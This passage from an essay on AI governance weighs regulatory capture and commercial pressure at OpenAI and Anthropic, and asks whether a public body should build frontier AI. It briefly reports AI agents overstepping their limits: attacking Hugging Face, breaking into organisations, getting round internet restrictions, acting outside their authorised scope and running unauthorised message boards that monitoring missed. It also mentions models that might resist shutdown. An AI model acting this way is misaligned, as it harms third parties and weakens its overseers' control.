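Stigler recommended deducing the real purpose of a regulation from its effects. This makes capture very easy to find, because every regulation benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. Someone who claims that a group has captured a policy should:

1. describe the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong;
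2. show that the policy moved away from it and towards the group's interest;
3. show that the group meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss apply this test to an 1892 letter in which a railway lawyer advised a client not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railway commission. The lawyer expected the commission to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. The letter shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted, though scholars have often cited it as evidence of capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to passing the test, but Carpenter and Moss have doubts even about that case.

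By this standard, nobody has shown that companies have captured Britain's AI Security Institute. Several of its senior people came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which makes capture plausible, but the institute has also reported major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. OpenAI's request for national safety rules is also ambiguous, because the company might want to restrain its rivals for everyone's good or to burden smaller rivals.

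The first part of the test is especially hard to meet in the case of AI. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers look for the public interest in the laws a legislature has passed, but that doesn't help where the legislature hasn't yet decided what it wants from AI.

The test can also miss real capture, since companies seldom write down their intentions. Carpenter and Moss accept this weakness because they think people allege capture far too readily.

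### How building changes the channels

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry might capture it. The experts worried mainly about companies obtaining no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned these channels most often:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
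|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems policymakers take up | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers and their work | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through the industry's prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much it affects policy, and a different 17 experts might have ranked the channels differently. The interviews also can't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because informed opinion about influence isn't proof that a policy changed. But they suggest that AI companies may influence what officials think about more than what officials are paid.

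Becoming a developer would affect each channel differently, and only dependence on companies for information would clearly shrink.

**Information.** *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their ignorance and ask dominant technology companies for help, even though those companies have a stake in the answer. If a company claimed that a proposed safeguard would make its model too slow to sell, a regulator with a comparable model could try the safeguard and measure the delay. The regulator would still need the companies' permission, or a legal right, to learn about their unreleased models. Developing its own model would also make it rely on chip makers and data-centre operators for information it hadn't needed before, such as when equipment will arrive and why it has failed.

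A governing body that is also a leading AI developer would buy far more from the companies it oversees than an ordinary regulator does. In Leicht's plan, chips and data centres take more than half the budget. The suppliers would be a small group with a strong interest in the next budget, the kind of group that Stigler expected to win political contests. The Atomic Energy Commission had about twenty contractor workers for each of its own employees in 1952, so its contractors could point to many jobs when Congress discussed the commission's future.

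The body would also find it hard to change suppliers, because a few firms dominate key steps in making advanced chips. Renting computing power could create a more awkward dependence, because Google and Microsoft both rent out data centres and develop AI. An agency that trained its model on their machines would be regulating companies it relied on.

Officials who hope to work for a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Carpenter and Moss mention a US communications regulator who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favoured the industry, and who joined a regulated company as a vice-president a little over a year later. They treat this as grounds for suspicion but not as proof.

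Advanced work could give technical staff a reason to stay at a public laboratory, but it would also train them in the skills that companies pay most for. Those who stayed would have reasons to want more chips, more colleagues and a larger next model. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that groups other than companies, such as labour unions, can capture a policy. A laboratory's staff could do so too, by persuading the legislature that solving any problem with AI requires a bigger laboratory.

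Leicht expects that a new laboratory would recruit most of its staff from existing frontier developers. If it did, they would bring the industry's outlook with them. Competition might make them less sympathetic to their old employers, and possibly too hostile to judge them fairly. But hardly any of them would question whether anyone should be training more capable models, and an overseer may have to ask that question.

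### A government threatens a company

Politicians can also make a regulator or a developer serve their own purposes. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of that week to agree. A senior defence official said that Hegseth would otherwise make sure the government invoked the Defense Production Act, "compelling them to be used by the Pentagon" (Copp and Duncan, *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, Washington Post). The Defense Department also threatened to end Anthropic's $200 million contract and label it a supply-chain risk.

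Presidents have used the act to secure medical supplies, baby formula and electricity. An expert quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said that no government had ever used it to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

The Pentagon said it wanted only lawful uses and had no interest in the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed on 26 February that the government, not private companies, should make military decisions, but refused to remove the two exclusions. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Mint's *Can Anthopic be blacklisted by Trump admin?* reports that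 Emil Michael, a defence official, publicly accused Amodei of trying to control military decisions.

In March the government carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in two courts. A California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for speaking publicly. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

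The appeals court's reasoning gives governments an argument for building their own models. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. A department that trained its own model wouldn't have to accept a supplier's restrictions. People who want elected governments to decide how armies fight may welcome that independence, but it would also remove an obstacle if the government wanted to use the model against its own citizens.

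Amodei gave the example of surveillance, writing that the US government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If an analyst needed an hour to do this for one person, covering 300 million people in a year would take 150,000 analysts working 2,000 hours each, and any of them might refuse or go to a newspaper. A capable model could do the work with a small staff. The staff could still refuse, but a government that owned the model would not also need a company's consent or a legal means of forcing it.

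Anthropic's refusal had limited direct effect, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions* reports that the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google, OpenAI and xAI over battlefield uses, and that xAI had already agreed to put its model on classified networks. Keeping AI out of a particular use would have required every capable supplier to refuse. Anthropic did make the dispute public, so senators could object and judges had to decide what the law allowed.

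### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5, which prompted Leicht's plan, showed how much a government can do without its own AI laboratory. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, days after the model's release. The directive required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's employees, from using Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

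Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, although the order did not require a general shutdown. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the government then lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix the flaws. It said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound minor, and the government may have known more than it told the company. Outsiders had no good way to judge, because the government had not set out its evidence.

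This case is a problem for the argument that a body must build AI to steer it. The government used export law and a letter to take the leading model off the market in an evening. The order was crude, and better technical knowledge might have made it narrower, but that knowledge would not have given the government more power over Anthropic than it already had.

If the government had had its own frontier model when it sent the letter, an order that removed the leading private model would also have removed the government's strongest competitor. Stigler expected industries to lobby the state to keep rivals out, but a state with its own laboratory could keep them out itself. Even if officials had acted only out of concern for safety, Anthropic's customers would have had reason to doubt it, and rival companies could never be sure that the next safety order wasn't about market share.

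Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Such a process would make abuse harder whether or not the government also had a model.

### Public owners and private owners

Four days before the order, the R Street Institute published Thierer's case against government control of AI. He objects both to "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, and to "soft" versions such as shareholdings and profit-sharing partnerships. He says both assume that AI is too important to leave to competition. He argues that officials would then decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. He also argues that past state control of communications technologies shows dangers to free speech and innovation.

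His point about speech matters more for AI than for most industries, because a government that controls a widely used AI model can influence what millions of people read when they ask about a politician, a war or the government itself. It could do this quietly through training, without censoring anyone.

Thierer prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. These would avoid making the government a competitor, but they wouldn't remove its power to single out a company. The June order, for example, used existing export controls against one company's models. General rules need officials to enforce them, and an industry or a president can influence those officials too.

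Defenders of a public laboratory can fairly reply that private owners also concentrate power and answer to fewer people. Leicht considers a future in which frontier systems threaten the state's monopoly on violence and make their owners as powerful as nations. A handful of unelected executives would then hold that power. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate a public agency and cut its budget, while an AI company's customers can only take their business elsewhere.

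But formal accountability doesn't guarantee much in practice. Leicht describes an American executive that acts on personal loyalties and hastily gathered evidence, while Congress is too paralysed to intervene. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthopic ultimatum on guardrails* (2026) quotes the legal publication Lawfare, which complained that a defence secretary and a company's chief executive were haggling over the terms of military AI when Congress should have set them. Neither man had been elected, and if Claude had been transferred to the government, the defence secretary would no longer have had to negotiate with the company.

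The number of developers matters as much as who owns them. An executive who controls one of several similar models can refuse to supply a government but can't stop it from getting AI elsewhere. If only one company had a leading model, the same refusal would be a veto over national policy, and the case for public control would be much stronger. At the end of 2026 the leading companies are close in capability, so none has that veto. Even a company that did would lack the state's legal powers to tax, arrest and forbid, whereas a government that owned the only leading model would have those powers as well as control of the model.

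### When the captured body holds the technology

Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak from strong capture by asking whether the public would be better off with no regulation. Suppose, hypothetically, that honest AI rules would benefit the public by $10 billion a year compared with no rules. If companies weaken the rules until the benefit falls to $4 billion, capture is weak, and the public should keep the regulator and repair it. If companies use the rules to keep out newcomers, so that the rules do $2 billion more harm than good, capture is strong, and abolishing or replacing the regulator would make sense.

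A regulator that only regulates can therefore do great damage, but the public can end its power by having it abolished. When Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, it didn't have to decide who would take over anything dangerous. If a body with a frontier model were abolished, somebody would have to take over the model, the data centres and the staff, and would acquire the power that had made the body dangerous. The government could delete the model, but it might hesitate if its armed forces relied on the model, and it could not be certain that nobody had kept a copy.

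A captured body that only regulates AI can still contribute to a catastrophe by approving a model it should have stopped. But without a regulator the company could have released that model anyway, so the body would be failing to prevent a disaster, and perhaps reassuring people who would otherwise have been careful. A captured body that also develops AI could cause a disaster itself, for example by using its model for cyberattacks or repression on a politician's orders.

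It is harder to say whether an ordinary regulator or one that also develops AI would be easier to correct. Capture by an industry can last a long time because the losers are scattered and each loses little. The Civil Aeronautics Board had been running for 37 years when senators held hearings on it in 1975. If an AI agency used its powers to favour its own model, the losers would be a few rich companies with good lawyers, and they would complain at once. A frontier laboratory also needs enormous sums every year, so a legislature could make it fall behind within months by cutting off its funding. An ordinary regulator can survive for decades on a budget few people notice.

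These advantages are much weaker when the victims are citizens. People may not know that the government is using a model to watch them, and even a model a year out of date can sort through their records. Anthropic could take the government to court because it was a separate company with its own money and a product to withhold. Employees of a state laboratory could resign or speak to the press, but would find it much harder to keep the model from a minister who wanted to use it.

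A captured body can do more harm if it holds the technology, and is probably harder to correct in the cases that matter most. The risk is smallest if its laboratory is one of several and private rivals can still refuse, complain and sue, and greatest if the body has the exclusive right to develop the technology. An international body might spread control among governments through its voting rules, but if those failed there would be no other developer to turn to. However, that right also made the 1946 plan's warning signal so clear, and it would give a governance body more influence than a short lead or a good example could.

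## Mission-driven companies and the pressure for profit

No public body is known to have built a frontier model, so the best evidence of how building AI affects an organisation's judgement comes from companies with a self-declared public mission. OpenAI and Anthropic were both started by people who feared what advanced AI might do and decided to build it anyway. Neither company had government funding or an exclusive right to develop advanced AI, so both had to find investors and customers, which a public laboratory would not need to do.

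### The two promises in OpenAI's Charter

In 2018, while still a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI published a Charter setting out how it would pursue its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity, and argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone "would be insufficient".

OpenAI did not explain what advocacy lacked. A laboratory a year behind the leaders might be enough if OpenAI needed knowledge, but if it needed influence, it would have to stay at or near the front for as long as the technology kept advancing.

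The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This promise makes leadership a means to an end, since OpenAI's lead is worth defending only while no careful rival is closer to AGI.

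The two promises are consistent on paper, but OpenAI decides when to switch from the first to the second. Its managers would have to conclude that a competitor was careful, was ahead and would probably succeed soon, and they could put off each of those judgements. When a different company takes the lead on Epoch's index every few weeks, a company that is behind can always expect to be ahead by next quarter. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the second promise, although Anthropic says it shares OpenAI's concern for safety and has at times had the leading model.

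Stopping has also become far more expensive for OpenAI. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its early years. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. If OpenAI had stopped competing in 2018, when it was a nonprofit, it would have disappointed some donors, but stopping now would probably destroy most of its market value.

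### How capital turns into pressure

Critics of mission-driven developers argue that staying at the frontier takes capital, and that the investors who supply it expect a return. To provide one, the company needs products it can sell. Successful products attract rivals, and the company then has release dates to meet and investors whose rights it must respect. In their view, a safety delay now harms the company in ways it would not have harmed a small nonprofit, even if everyone at the company is as sincere as before.

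OpenAI foresaw in its Charter that it would need "substantial resources", and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. Its leaders considered many ways of raising money, including a cryptocurrency. In 2019 they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn profits only up to a cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was a serious attempt to give investors a return without giving them an unlimited interest in growth.

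The attempt failed when OpenAI needed much more money. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless the company restructured to let them own shares without caps. This is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of investors setting a condition that changed the organisation.

Other parts of the history don't fit the chain well, and they suggest that a developer that never needs a profit could still end up in a race. OpenAI's founders set out to surpass Google, which they considered the leader in AI, before the investors and the products came. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the company's lawyers used the same rivalry to justify the restructuring in court. People who left OpenAI also founded two more competitors. Musk left in 2018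 and later started xAI, and the seven founders of Anthropic left in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

### The chief executive's dismissal and return

In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors fired Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, from the news site SAN, reports that former directors later testified in court about their decision.

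The directors had formal control of the company, and their legal duty was to the mission. But most of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless Altman returned. If the directors had refused, the nonprofit might have been left in control of a company with almost no employees.

The evidence that OpenAI put profit ahead of its mission when it reinstated Sam Altman in 2023 is weak, though people often cite his return as the moment when it did. When the directors fired him, they said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not accuse him of putting sales before safety. The employees who supported him had shares whose value depended on the outcome, but many may also have been loyal to him or thought the board had acted badly.

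The episode is better evidence of the limits of an overseer inside a developer. The right to dismiss the chief executive gives an overseer little power if the staff can resign together and carry on elsewhere. An outside regulator is less vulnerable to that threat because it doesn't depend on the company's staff.

### What the restructuring kept and gave up

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let its company run the business while a separate nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and could have challenged this plan, obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the three arrangements.

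| Question | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes, including its management | No | It appoints the directors, can dismiss them and has approval rights over safety and security |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Who gets profits above the caps? | The nonprofit | OpenAI planned to remove the caps | OpenAI removed the caps |
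| Does the nonprofit have the right to govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |
| How much of the company does it own? | About 2 per cent | Perhaps 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, and possibly more later |

The most valuable concession concerns the nonprofit board's safety and security committee, which can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. If the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle intervene.

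However, at the time of the restructuring, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. To stop a release, they would have to overrule a company they also directed. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

The nonprofit has a large financial stake too. Its shares were worth about $130 billion, so a safety decision that lowered the company's value by 1 per cent would have cost it $1.3 billion on paper. It will receive more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of nearly 17 per cent a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards speed and might bias the committee. Although the nonprofit would spend its gains on charity, the prospect of that money could still influence its oversight.

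OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its tax filings. In 2016 it wanted to advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and from 2022 it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing it released in November 2025 has neither phrase. Gioino quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor, who wrote that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission statement didn't mention it. I find the removal of the phrase about financial return more informative, because it reflects a change that had already happened.

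Wording is weak evidence of how a company behaves, and other documents support the opposite conclusion. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the Charter, including the promise to stop and assist. But OpenAI did not put that promise into its certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that the promise is legally binding.

In his lawsuit, Musk claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity," and he asked the court to undo the restructuring. In May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed the case. The jury did not decide whether the accusation was true, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk announced an appeal.

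The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI did anything wrong. Some testimony helped the company. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit arm, and two law professors saw nothing wrong with the arm OpenAI created, which had generated a great deal of value for the nonprofit. That answers the complaint that the charity lost money, but a richer nonprofit may still have less control over how its company builds AI.

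### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders chose a different set of safeguards. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This lets the directors legally turn down profits but does not require them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had a duty to accept Musk's very high offer even if they thought him unsuitable. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could also have considered his suitability.

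The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors. Its five trustees act through a single special share that pays them nothing and that they cannot sell. News reports often say the trust elects four of the seven directors, but La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story, gives a more complicated account.

| Board seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
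| Three | The trust |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1 per cent of the votes |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |

According to the story, the founders were expected to control the nominating committee, and the trust also needs the committee's consent to remove the seventh director. If the trustees and the founders came into conflict, each side would have filled three seats alone, and the seventh director, whom both had accepted, would have the deciding vote.

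Anthropic's trust has no direct power over the company's work. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it cannot dismiss the chief executive, and nothing in its described powers lets it halt a release. To do either, it would have to persuade or replace its directors, who would still need a fourth vote. OpenAI's nonprofit committee has the stronger power to stop a model directly, but Anthropic's trustees have no shares in the company that might make them hesitate.

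The founders can also get rid of the trust, but only if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders does too, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines the founders and employees joining forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of tests.

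So the trust is a weak restraint on founders who agree with one another, though it should be more useful against their successors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic plans that once most of the founders have left, their controlling share will disappear and the trust's influence will grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. But he doubts that it is a safety body, and thinks it looks more like a board for good corporate governance.

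### What the stock market adds

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the new shareholders cannot outvote either the founders or the trust. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company also warned them that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Investors who buy shares after such a warning can hardly claim a right to the fastest possible release.

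Much of the pressure comes from contracts. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion due, and it would also have to pay salaries.

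Waiting a few months for a model would not ruin Anthropic. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private sale of shares brought in roughly $105 billion more. Together these would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. But the remaining commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing to meet them.

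Some contracts also make waiting more wasteful. Anthropic will pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. Google's parent company both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Amazon and Google hold shares without ordinary voting rights, so they have little formal power over safety decisions, but Anthropic owes them the money whatever it decides.

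The same accounts also show the need for products. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Mowshowitz blames the loss partly on models that customers liked less than competitors' models, and expects the newer Opus 5.5 to restore growth. If he is right, a company recovers from a bad quarter by releasing a better model, and extra safety work before the release delays that recovery.

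Employees now have a lot to lose from such a delay. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though a few people probably hold much of the total. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost staff $23 billion in total. Most can sell no more than a tenth of their shares at first, so the price in the following months matters to them. Tallarita expects the share price to react when safety decisions hurt profits, and expects private investors to then put pressure on the company.

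Amodei has argued that the conflict is smaller than it looks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he told *Fortune* that businesses want models they can understand and control, so safety helps to sell them. This is persuasive for everyday reliability, since a bank will pay more for a model that follows its instructions. But the bank has much less reason to pay for another month of tests against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

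A listing also makes the company easier for outsiders to monitor. Anthropic must publish its finances, and Gadinis expects investors' questions to reveal more about safety. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors its models might resist shutdown, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu of the Wharton School responded that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

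On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in the safety of Anthropic's systems, and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Eleven days later, he disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic's computing commitments were spread evenly over time, about $8 billion would fall due in six weeks. The delay surely cost less than that, because most of the computing power could serve customers or do other research in the meantime.

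### Why both companies paused in 2026

Commercial pressure does not always prevail, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work while rivals were close. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's wider pause in September. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

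| Decision | What had happened | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks without training aimed at deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned run | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Two weeks or more of some training |
| Anthropic, August: no outside cyber evaluations, and a pause in its riskier training environments | Its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks of some training |
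| OpenAI, September: a pause in most training and tool use with its most capable models | An agent had got round internet restrictions during training | A real competitive disadvantage, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI, September: no release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope | Sales of that model, though GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November |

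Liability and reputation explain much about the August decisions. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has strong reasons to prevent it from happening again, whatever its mission. The legal risk was also growing. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm.

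Political pressure is harder to separate from these motives. In June the US government had taken Anthropic's leading model off the market with one letter, so both companies knew that another public accident might lead to similar action. OpenAI also had to consider the two attorneys general, who could ask whether its safety committee was doing its job. Altman said in September that OpenAI had postponed its own stock market listing, so it did not have to explain the pauses to new shareholders. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it postponed the listing for that reason.

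OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a company judging itself honestly, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and no one outside the company is reported to have been harmed. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, and a business that gave it access to customer accounts might sue. A company with no interest in its mission might therefore have held the model back too.

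A clearer test would be a model that customers wanted and whose dangers fell mainly on other people, with no recent accident. Claude Mythos Preview came close in April, when Anthropic kept it from the public because hackers could have used it. Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders had agreed about this but had also felt they were "leading the pack". In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. The November training delay is also useful evidence, because Amodei said no security incident had prompted it and Anthropic's rivals were close behind.

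I think the mission probably contributed to some of these decisions, but none of them shows that it would have been enough alone. They do show that a company under commercial pressure will not always carry on.

The integrity premise requires more, because it holds that building AI will not distort the builder's judgement. In the earlier invented example, an impartial regulator delayed a model if the risk of an accident was above 1 per cent, while an agency that had built the model delayed it only if the risk was above 2.5 per cent. If an accident raised both their estimates to 5 per cent, both would stop. A pause after an accident therefore doesn't show which threshold a company uses.

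The two months before the attack on Hugging Face are more revealing. During that time, OpenAI either missed its models' unauthorised message boards or failed to stop them. Bad monitoring could explain this just as well as bias. But a regulator that saw the same behaviour in a model it hadn't built would have had less reason to hope it was harmless.

The pauses also didn't affect the companies' main source of income. They applied to training, testing and an unreleased model, and neither company is known to have withdrawn a model that customers were already paying for. Withdrawing one would be a harder decision. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of having to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense". Two customers also provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so a withdrawal that upset either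 of them would quickly affect its income.

### What a publicly funded developer could expect

A public laboratory would avoid several of these pressures. It would have no share price, and its staff would not lose millions if a release was delayed. It could give its models away or withhold them for a year without breaking a promise to investors. It would also have no investors who could make $6.6 billion in funding conditional on removing the limits on their profits.

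A governing body that developed AI would still need money, but it would have to ask a legislature instead of investors. Legislators can't measure its success by sales, so they would look for other visible signs, such as a launch, a high place on an index or a lead over China. The Atomic Energy Commission had no shareholders, yet when Lewis Strauss defended its budget in 1956, he gave a congressman the ground-breaking date for a reactor the commission had not yet approved.

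A laboratory funded by annual appropriations could face more of this pressure than Anthropic does. Anthropic's reserves could cover more than three years of commitments at the coming year's rate. The laboratory might have to explain a six-week delay to a committee about to vote on its funding. Its contracts for chips and electricity would probably run longer than its budget, so it would owe money it had not yet received.

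What happened at OpenAI in November 2023 could happen in much the same way at a public laboratory. If a minister halted a project, the people who knew how to run it could resign. They would have better-paid jobs to go to, and the minister could replace them only slowly. Civil servants would be less likely than OpenAI's staff to have a fortune at stake, but they might be just as attached to their leader and their work.

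OpenAI's restructuring suggests, more hopefully, that outside officials can restrain an AI developer. The company kept its nonprofit's power to halt a release because two public officials insisted on it. They had a legal right to intervene even though they built no AI themselves. A public laboratory would also need an outside overseer with legal authority to intervene and no stake in the laboratory's success.

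A legislature could relieve some of the pressure by guaranteeing funding for several years at a time, so that a year without notable results would not threaten the laboratory's budget. But cutting off funding is one of the few reliable ways to stop a public developer that has begun to serve interests other than the public's, and each additional year of guaranteed funding would make such a developer harder to stop.

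## Designs that separate the developer from the overseer

If a legislature can stop a public developer only by cutting off its funding, its control is slow and clumsy. An overseer outside the laboratory could act faster if it had the legal power to halt a model, enough information to judge it and nothing to lose from the delay. Several plans for AI would meet at least some of these conditions. They differ in who builds AI, who oversees it and whether anyone else may build it.

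### Five ways to divide the work

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, suggest protecting their proposed consortium's monopoly on advanced AI by forbidding all other training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. The ban would cover models well below the frontier, such as the Swiss model Apertus, which took about six times that many calculations to train. Cloud-computing companies already record the size of their customers' training runs, and member governments would order them to refuse any above the limit.

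The consortium would first try to match existing models using designs that it could prove safe. If it failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Anthropic gave up a similar promise because its rivals might not have stopped too. A worldwide ban would remove that problem if governments could enforce it. But *Taking control* (2023), which recommends the same consortium, would also have it prevent others from illegally developing advanced AI, so any company it accused of secret training would be a competitor.

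In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a coalition of governments pay companies to build AGI. The coalition would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, they could train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations only with the project's approval and with checks that the model could not automate much AI research.

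Other countries that held back would get shares, limited access to the models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

Hiring a company only partly separates the builder from the board that supervises it. The governments on the board would own shares in the project and profit from its models. They would also decide whether anybody else could train a comparable model, so each refusal would protect their own investment. MacAskill calls his support for such a project tentative and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that Forethought, the research group that published it, does not currently plan to take most of this work further.

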